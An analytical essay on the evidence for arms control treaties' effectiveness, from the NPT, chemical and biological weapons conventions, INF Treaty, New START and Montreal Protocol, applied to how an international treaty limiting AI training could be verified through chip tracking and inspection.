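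Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* According to CSIS, they built a statistical model of each country in each year, including its estimated likelihood of ratifying the NPT. They then looked for pairs of country-years that were alike in the model, except that one country had joined the treaty and the other had not.

For example, suppose two countries have similar wealth, face similar military threats, and each have a 60% chance of ratifying in a given year according to the model, but only one has joined. Comparing them is fairer than comparing a peaceful member with a non-member that is preparing for war. Fuhrmann and Lupu assembled a sample of such matches and used a regression to estimate how membership changed the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons.

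They put the yearly chance at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members, almost six times as high. They also found that members were less likely to succeed in acquiring a weapon.

Small yearly chances add up. If each year is independent of the others, the chance that a country pursues nuclear weapons at least once in ten years is

members: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11%

non-members: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50%.

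The years are unlikely to be independent. A weapons programme usually lasts for years, so a country that pursues a bomb this year will probably do so next year. In the extreme case, if the same countries pursued weapons throughout the decade and no others started, the ten-year figures would equal the yearly ones, 1.14% and 6.65%.

Averages can also hide large differences between countries. Suppose one non-member in ten has a 66.5% chance of pursuing weapons each year and the other nine have none. The average is still 6.65%, but after ten years only about 10% of the non-members would have pursued weapons, not 50%. A war, a new leader or an ally's promise of protection can also change a country's risk within the decade. The ten-year calculation shows how much a small yearly difference could matter, but it is a poor forecast of how many countries would pursue nuclear weapons without the treaty.

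### Intentions that nobody can match

Fuhrmann and Lupu could match countries only on what they could observe or estimate, and governments hide their nuclear ambitions. CSIS distinguishes three kinds of treaty member. Some states never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or in return for the promise of civilian nuclear technology, and were then constrained by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In the third group, a later government regretted that its predecessor had joined, but feared that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, whose members also claim that they never wanted nuclear weapons.

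Hidden ambitions could in principle explain the whole result. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and that a country which secretly wants the bomb has a 20% chance of pursuing it each year, whether or not it is a member. If 5.7% of the matched members and 33.25% of the matched non-members secretly want it, the yearly rates are

members: 0.057 × 0.20 = 1.14%

non-members: 0.3325 × 0.20 = 6.65%.

Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated these rates. To address this kind of objection, they tested how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn their finding. CSIS reports that it would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the effect.

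In the invented example, secret ambition could explain away the whole difference only if it were almost six times as common among non-members as among members that looked the same in the model. If it were only twice as common, the treaty would still have cut the yearly rate by about two-thirds. A sixfold difference would be implausible for most hidden traits, but it is less so here because a government that secretly wants nuclear weapons has an obvious reason to stay out of a treaty that forbids them. The matching should have removed some of the difference in ambition, but nobody can measure how much remains.

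Hidden ambitions can also make the treaty look less effective than it is. A government might join to obtain civilian technology or avert suspicion while it works on a bomb. Such governments raise the recorded rate of weapons pursuit among members.

Missing data probably make the treaty look more effective than it is. Members have more reason than non-members to conceal a weapons programme, because having one breaks their promise. Inspectors missed most of Iraq's secret programme until the 1991 war exposed it. If researchers had failed to record half of the years in which members pursued weapons, the members' true rate would be about 2.3%, and non-members would be roughly three times as likely as members to pursue weapons, rather than six times. So few countries have sought nuclear weapons that reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

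Comparing members with non-members also misses any effect the treaty has on both. If a country stays out but decides against building a bomb because its neighbour has joined, the treaty has prevented a weapons programme. In the comparison, that country still counts as a non-member that showed restraint, which makes membership look less important. This indirect effect may be most of the benefit of an agreement meant to stop a race.

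CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's work the most credible statistical answer so far but says that it cannot prove the treaty caused the difference, which seems right. The study makes it hard to argue that the NPT does nothing, because a sceptic would have to assume a very large hidden difference between countries that otherwise look alike. It is much weaker evidence for the size of the effect, so the sixfold gap is better read as an upper estimate of membership's effect on the member itself.

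### Evidence that could do better

An ideal experiment would assign membership at random. The nearest substitute is the method that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used for Responsible Care. Applying it to the NPT would require something that pushes a country to join but does not otherwise influence its nuclear plans, which is hard to find. Pressure from an ally does not qualify, because an ally that insists on membership may also offer military protection, which reduces the need for a bomb. A ratification delayed by a crowded parliamentary calendar would be a better candidate, but such delays may be too short for any effect to be measurable.

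Researchers could also study the effect of stronger inspections. After its inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, which strengthened its inspections. Countries have accepted the protocol at different times, so researchers could check whether signs of weapons work declined in each country after it accepted. The results would be hard to interpret, because states with something to hide can refuse the protocol, and better inspections may uncover more violations even as they deter others.

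Government archives can show why a particular country held back, which statistics cannot. If the records of a state that joined contain no plans for a bomb, the treaty probably changed little there. If they show that officials prepared a programme and then abandoned it because inspectors would find out, the treaty had an effect. Records of a later government that considered withdrawing and decided against it would be just as useful. Archives have gaps, and officials may give a respectable reason for a decision they made to save money. But a few well-documented decisions would be better evidence of why countries hold back than another regression on the same countries.

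An AI treaty between two or three states would offer even fewer cases than the NPT, and probably no comparable states outside it. Researchers would have to judge its effect by comparing what each member did with what it had planned. Before signing, governments could give inspectors a sealed record of the data centres and training runs they intended to fund over the next few years. They might exaggerate their plans to make their later restraint look greater, so the inspectors would need to check the record against budgets and chip orders that predate the negotiations.

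## Why some arms control treaties held and others failed

The histories of individual treaties can help explain why some held and others collapsed, if we ask the same questions about each: what it limited, whether outsiders could see a violation, who inspected, what consequences a breach carried, and whether the parties still wanted the weapon.

### The danger of proving compliance

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control can fail because the inspections needed to expose cheating also reveal military weaknesses. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for failure, is incomplete on this account because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to expose cheating, but not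 so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping its word.

A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements can clash. Suppose a state that cheats has a chance λ of completing a weapon within a year, and that monitoring catches an unfinished attempt with probability τ. Let G be the value of having the weapon rather than being caught, k the cost of the attempt, and S the benefit of the agreement that a cheat would lose. The state complies if

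[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

With invented values of 50 for G, 2 for k and 15 for S, monitoring must catch at least 42% of attempts if a year's work has a 20% chance of producing the weapon. If the weapon is harder to build and the chance is 10%, catching 11% is enough. If any inspections able to catch more than 30% would also give the other side what it needs for a successful attack, the two states can agree to limit the harder weapon but not the easier one. Gan's model of an AI agreement also has a minimum detection rate, but no maximum.

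States can avoid the problem if spies or satellites already show them enough of a rival's weapons. Limits therefore work better on weapons that are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian. Ceilings also work better than bans, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a rival that already has a hundred.

The naval treaties signed in Washington and London between the world wars fit this account. They limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard. The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft, which they could expand quickly with conscripts and civilian factories. Inspection could have worked, as Allied supervisors had shown in Germany after 1919. But Britain did not want inspectors to see how far its military stocks had fallen, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the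 cupboard". If France learned of the shortage, it might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check but would have meant giving up cars and lorries. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of states that want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a more disputed case. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed his weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, although it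 had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that, without this conflict between transparency and security, the two sides would have avoided the 2003 war. Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered sites across the country, including palaces, and found no stockpiles, yet the United States invaded four months later. By then Washington wanted a new government in Iraq as well as proof of disarmament.

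### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation.

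In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could complain to the UN Security Council if they suspected a violation, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed, after a senior scientist had defected and described it.

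Even with full access, inspectors would have struggled to verify compliance, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it quickly. From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this kind of failure when inspections would reveal too little to prove compliance but more than the host will accept.

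A 1992 agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia to visit one another's biological sites had already broken down for similar reasons. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their stockpiles and relevant chemical plants. Inspectors check the declarations, watch members destroy the weapons, and routinely visit commercial plants. Large chemical arsenals are easier to inspect than biological ones because they can weigh thousands of tonnes and take years to destroy. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons, completing the destruction of the about 72,000 tonnes that members had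 declared.

However, a state can leave weapons out of its declaration. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces later used sarin and chlorine. When investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for a sarin attack in 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. The United States launched missile strikes in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. These penalties came after the attacks, and Russia's protection made them less certain.

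The convention also provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member can demand a search of any site in another member state at short notice. The host must admit the inspectors, though it can cover sensitive equipment. No government has used this power. A government that did could damage its reputation if the inspectors found nothing, and the host might already have moved the evidence. It could also expect a similar demand in return. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work.

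### How inspectors told one missile from another

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers in 1964, but in 1972 they agreed to limits through the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missiles in fixed silos. Smaller missiles on mobile launchers could move at night, so limiting those required inspectors.

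The first negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, stalled partly over an American demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because it would let Soviet inspectors see stealth technology and radar. When talks resumed in 1985, the two sides began looking for inspections that would reveal less.

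The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. But the Soviet Union wanted to keep making the SS-25, a permitted missile with a longer range, at a factory in Votkinsk that had also assembled the SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars.

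| | SS-20, banned | SS-25, permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Two | Three |
| Length of second stage | 2.87 metres | 3.07 metres |
| Nuclear warheads | Three | One |

The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how the Americans told banned missiles from permitted ones at a Soviet missile plant. Up to 30 inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its exits day and night, but could not go inside. When a railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could weigh, measure and X-ray it to find the dimensions of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and look inside. Soviet inspectors monitored a former missile plant at Magna, Utah.

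Random openings would have been a weak check without the X-rays. If the factory shipped 100 missiles in a year and one was an SS-20, eight openings would have had an 8% chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been 58%. The openings were therefore more useful for detecting cheating large enough to matter militarily.

At bases that had switched from SS-20s to SS-25s, inspectors measured neutrons outside the closed canister, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains. The SS-20's three warheads give off a different neutron pattern from the SS-25's one. In 1989 the Americans took reference readings from known missiles of both types. If a later reading was within 50% of the reference, the missile counted as permitted. Otherwise the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also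 pick one canister at random to be opened, regardless of the readings.

These methods still caused disputes. In March 1990 the Soviets objected to the operating and safety procedures for the X-ray system and let three missile-carrying railcars leave without a scan. The American commander had one canister opened, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to Moscow. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes that left the scanner just as useful, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The scanner was running by the end of the month. This dispute was easier to settle because both governments wanted the treaty to work.

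Under the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by June 1991, according to NATO. The right to inspect ended in 2001, after only 13 years, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence when it concluded in 2014 that Russia was violating the treaty. The State Department repeated that finding several times up to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

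The United States and NATO demanded that Russia verifiably destroy its 9M729 missile. Russia consistently denied breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and the US Department of Defense said it would develop ground-launched missiles. China, which had never been a party, had built many missiles in the banned range, which gave Washington another reason to leave. Withdrawal was a poor punishment because it freed Russia to deploy the 9M729 openly.

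New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. Under the inspection rules reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, each missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, so inspectors could match it to the other side's records.

To check the number of warheads, inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its front section. The host covered these objects to hide their design. If the host said an object was not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors could test the claim with a neutron detector (*New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, 2018). They could therefore confirm the count without learning how the warheads worked.

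Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits. President Putin complained that the Americans wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases soon after Ukraine had attacked some of them with what he claimed was Western help. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that a state will refuse inspectors from a country that is arming its enemy in a war. But Putin may also have wanted to pressure Washington over Ukraine. Researchers cannot yet compare Russia's public complaints with private records, as they can for Britain in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1990s.

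New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had supported an extension, but President Trump called it badly negotiated and wanted a future agreement to include China. According to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026), China had an estimated 600 warheads and refused to join any agreement until the two larger powers made substantial cuts. Russia wanted Britain and France to take part as well. No treaty now limits American and Russian nuclear arsenals, although the two countries had worked out how to count each other's weapons.

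### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

The NPT allows five countries to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. In return for not acquiring them, the other members keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and all members promise to pursue disarmament. Members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026).

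The IAEA's safeguards work like a financial audit. Each member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material. Inspectors compare these declarations with what they find, and use seals, cameras and samples to detect diversion. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. If a state could use the material directly in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the diversion of that amount within about a month.

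Coe and Vaynman explain why nuclear inspectors concentrate on fissile material. The reactors and enrichment plants that produce it are large, few and slow. A state could turn the material into a bomb at any of its military bases, and inspecting those would expose far more secrets. But safeguards on declared material can miss a secret plant, as they did in Iraq before 1991.

North Korea's case shows a different weakness. In 1992 IAEA samples contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea refused further access and announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal during talks. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal.

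A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice if it claims that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions on North Korea only after it tested a nuclear device in October 2006, 14 years after inspectors had found a problem with its nuclear programme. Other governments had time to act but no good options, because a military strike risked a war that could devastate South Korea, and China feared the effects of severe pressure on its neighbour.

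Iran stayed in the treaty and faced heavier penalties. Under a separate 2015 agreement, it gave inspectors extensive access to its nuclear plants but not to military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argued that easier access to the bases might also have given the United States useful targeting information. The United States and Israel later attacked Iranian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Other governments now have more reason to fear that inspections could help an attacker, whether or not they did in this case.

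The attacks also divided the NPT's 2026 review conference. After four weeks of talks, its president announced on 22 May that members could not agree on a final document. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

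The two previous conferences had failed. In 2015 the United States blocked a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional dispute caused the deadlock each time and that future conferences should not focus on such disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that the problem is broader, because several countries are ready to obstruct agreement and the five recognised nuclear powers are reluctant to discuss disarmament seriously.

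Chatham House's explanation fits the draft better. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that negotiators had already removed a call for talks on a successor to New START and any concern about North Korea's programme, and still could not agree. Members remained bound by the treaty without a new document. Agreement at a conference does not guarantee action either, since members adopted 13 steps towards disarmament in 2000 and the nuclear powers have not carried out most of them.

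### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful treaty outside arms control is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people and ecosystems from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosols. The treaty has been ratified by 198 parties, and the ozone layer is healing, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

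Companies could replace CFCs in most uses. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits and could expect to sell the substitutes. Governments have found it harder to phase out uses that have no good substitute. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because nothing else works as well.

Article 4 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also makes it costly to stay out by restricting trade with non-members in the chemicals the treaty covers. Taiwan cannot join because it is not a UN member, but it follows the rules to protect its industry from trade barriers, according to a report by its government.

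Developing countries received extra time to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 pays their added compliance costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. In 2023 members agreed to add nearly $1 billion to the fund for the next three years.

The Montreal Protocol's first limits would only have halved the use of the main CFCs, but members can tighten existing limits without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, according to the text published by METI, Japan's industry ministry. In November 1992 they brought forward the end of most CFC production in rich countries to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* says this change bound every member from September 1993. Adding new types of chemical still requires an amendment that each state must ratify. An amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate, had 169 ratifications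 nine years after its adoption.

Countries report their own production, but scientists can check the global total by measuring the air. In 2018 they detected an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Air measurements do not always identify the source, however. HFC-23 emissions inferred from these measurements are 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than reports and industry estimates can explain, and the cause is unknown.

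The Montreal Protocol's early effect is also disputed. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs before the limits applied because doing so was in their own interest. Their argument is weaker for developing countries, which phased out CFCs later and received money to do so. Inspecting a CFC factory would also reveal few military secrets, so ozone negotiators did not face the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

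### Agreements on weapons that states still wanted

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Its paper draws on the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book argued that arms control must fail. If the institute and Gray are right, treaties can remove only weapons their members no longer need.

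| Agreement and what it limited | Could outsiders see a breach? | Who inspected | Cost of a breach | Did members still want what it limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interwar naval treaties: large warships | Yes | Nobody | Rivals would build more ships | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention: all biological weapons | Rarely | Nobody | Little for the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union did |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: all chemical weapons | Large stockpiles, but not small ones | The OPCW | Air strikes and lost voting rights for Syria | Most did not, but Syria did |
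| INF Treaty: intermediate-range missiles | With inspectors | Each side, until 2001 | The end of the treaty | Less in 1987, but Russia did later |
| New START: long-range nuclear forces | Launchers by satellite, warheads with inspectors | Each side, until 2020 | The end of the treaty | Yes, within the limits |
| NPT: nuclear weapons in all but five members | Usually at declared sites | The IAEA | From little to military attack | Some did |
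| Montreal Protocol: ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes, in the air | No international inspectorate | Possible loss of trade rights and aid | Less as substitutes appeared |

The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, which each banned a whole class of weapon for everyone, support the sceptics. Most major powers could give up these weapons because they had nuclear or modern conventional ones. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological ban and Syria on the chemical one because they still valued the weapons.

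Agreements that set ceilings do not fit the sceptics' claim. Naval powers in the 1920s cared greatly about battleships, yet the limits on them lasted until Japan's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936. The United States and Russia still depended on their nuclear forces when they accepted New START. A ceiling lets each side keep the weapon while avoiding the cost of an arms race.

The INF Treaty is the hardest case to classify. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including modern SS-20s. But it could aim longer-range missiles such as the SS-25 at many of the same targets, so it gave up less than it appeared to. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power only in 1985, and a different leader might not have reached that conclusion. According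 to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

Coe and Vaynman's theory is therefore better at explaining what kind of inspection rivals will accept than whether they want an agreement at all. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides must be open to a bargain before the details of enforcement matter. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of global arming over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspection could have prevented.

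The theory is also little help in predicting how long a treaty will last. The INF Treaty and New START ended after relations between the United States and Russia had worsened and China, which belonged to neither treaty, had become a serious military rival to the United States. Inspection methods were no less accurate than before. The ozone treaty's members could offer newcomers money and threaten them with lost trade, but the United States and Russia had nothing comparable to persuade China to limit its missiles.

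## Whether an AI treaty could be verified and would be signed

American inspectors at Votkinsk could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by weighing and X-raying a railcar. An AI model is a computer file that anyone who has it can copy, so inspectors would have to monitor what a developer needs to train and run a model, above all advanced chips. Monitoring very large projects this way looks achievable, although much of the equipment does not exist yet. Getting countries to sign would be harder, because the US government says it intends to win the AI race and China has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it in second place.

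### What inspectors could observe

Chips are the best place to start verifying a treaty, because few companies can make advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Each country would declare its AI chips. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removed any. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres, because a developer can spread one training run across many small sites.

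A data centre's power use shows roughly how hard its chips are working, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably use power readings to tell the two apart if a government were trying to deceive them, unless the inspectors could also see some of the code.

Training records can fill part of this gap through "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator shows what its chips were used for. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Inspectors confirm records covering 95% of that time, leaving about 1.1 million chip-hours unexplained. If a banned training run needs 5 million, it could not have been done at this site alone. But five such sites together would have 5.4 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the run, so inspectors would need nearly complete records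 from all of them.

Inspectors could check that the records are genuine by rerunning samples of the work in a data centre that both countries trust and comparing the results. They could also question staff, who know what a project was for.

All these methods work best on declared sites. Inspectors would also need confidence that a country had no hidden stock of chips, which depends on intelligence gathering and on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

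### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, which it calls layers. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and has not been peer reviewed.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | How a state might evade it |
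|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but not secure enough for this purpose | Tamper with the chips or their design |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research | Disguise the work or bypass the tap |
| Analogue sensors | Instruments such as power meters estimate the total work done, and inspectors rerun samples | Needs research | Supply false records that pass the checks |
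| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Usable now | Employ a small, loyal team or intimidate staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now | Prepare staff to lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | In use now | Keep the project secret or plant false information |

Features built into chips would give inspectors the fullest view, but each country would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or made, and existing chips that are not secure enough might need replacing. Taps and sensors could work with many chips already in use, although the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three until research makes substantial progress.

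Some technical methods are simpler. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger amount of data that chips must exchange to train a big model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables and hardware but not the company's code, which makes the method attractive to governments that want to protect secrets. It would also need only minor changes to existing technology.

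The verification layers that rely on people are ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet outsiders got a full description of it only after a senior scientist defected, and a secret AI project might need far fewer people.

Verification could also do harm. Inspectors might leak a company's methods, and a device that can shut down chips would give great power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

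### How much detection is enough

Let G be what a government gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if inspectors catch it, and p the chance that they do. Cheating pays when

(1 − p) × G > p × L.

If the gain G is 10 and the penalty L is 20, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection p reaches 10 / (10 + 20), or one third. Doubling the penalty to 40 lowers the required rate to 20%. But if a government expects a decisive advantage, so that G is 100, and the penalty is still 20, inspectors must catch 83% of attempts. The calculation holds only if the other side can still impose the penalty when it discovers the violation.

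Several weak methods can add up to one third. If six layers are independent and each catches only 7% of violations, together they catch

1 − 0.93⁶ ≈ 35%.

If only the three layers usable now were in place, each would need to catch about 13%. But these three may fail together. A government that picks a small, loyal team makes whistleblowing less likely, prepares the same people for interviews, and leaves fewer sources for foreign spies. Baker and colleagues are right to want technical layers as well, because a power meter's reading doesn't depend on the team's loyalty.

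Preventing a catastrophe takes much more monitoring than deterring a cautious government. To catch 95% of violations with three independent layers, each layer would have to catch 63%. In Gan's main example, catching 95% takes almost eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and more than four times as much as either country would pay for.

False alarms also limit verification. If inspectors make 200 checks a year and each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, there is an 87% chance of at least one false accusation that year. The countries would need a way to resolve these quickly, as American and Soviet experts did at Votkinsk. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate a breach in itself, so inspectors would not always have to prove what a country was hiding.

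### If software cannot be counted

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argue that missile inspections are a poor model for verifying an AI treaty. They write that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. No comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are learning to interpret models' internal workings, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

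Mauricio Baker, lead researcher on the RAND paper, had argued in a 2023 study of nuclear arms control that verification could become manageable with enough preparation. If inspectors can account for the chips that produced a model, they do not need to count its copies, just as nuclear inspectors concentrate on fissile material rather than finished bombs.

Baker's answer works for a rule about quantity, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, but less well for a rule that a model must be safe. Even if inspectors could prove that a developer tested the right model and reported the true score, the test might still miss the danger. Baker and colleagues accept this, and say that someone must separately determine whether a technical rule achieves its purpose. Counting chips also does little about existing models, because a model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

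A limit on computing power also goes out of date as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To hold capability constant, the limit must then fall by

3³ = 27 times in three years.

If the requirement falls sixfold a year, the limit must fall by a factor of 6³, or 216. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations would drop to about 4 × 10²² in the first case and 5 × 10²¹ in the second.

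Eventually the limit will cover projects too small for these inspection methods. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and that requirement falls threefold a year, the same run would need only 1,000 chips after about 4.2 years. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, this would take about 2.6 years. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips, so inspectors would by then have to watch many more sites, including universities and ordinary businesses.

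A treaty could slow this process by restricting research into more efficient training, as MIRI's draft would, but small experiments would be much harder to detect than large data centres. A limit on the original training run also would not stop developers from making a finished model more capable by training it further or giving it more computing time to answer each question.

The objection that software cannot be counted is therefore overstated for the largest projects today, but it becomes more persuasive each year. A treaty based on chips could gain a few years. It would need a way to lower its limits without every member ratifying the change, as the Montreal Protocol allows.

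### How long inspectors could keep up

As countries added chips during a pause, inspectors would have less time to catch a cheat, even if training never became more efficient. This is why the agreement in Gan's main example lasts only about 19 months, and small changes to the example can shorten that considerably.

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
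| None | 18.9 |
| Each country needs one month to restart its programme | 14.8 |
| Each country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| The follower depends less on copying the leader (61% of its early progress, not 81%) | 8.0 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing, but is still six months behind | Never |

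The last two rows matter most for the United States and China, because a rival that does its own research can continue after the leader stops. At half the monitoring cost, even two countries with equal computing power could begin an agreement. Investing in cheap inspection methods might therefore determine whether a pause is possible.

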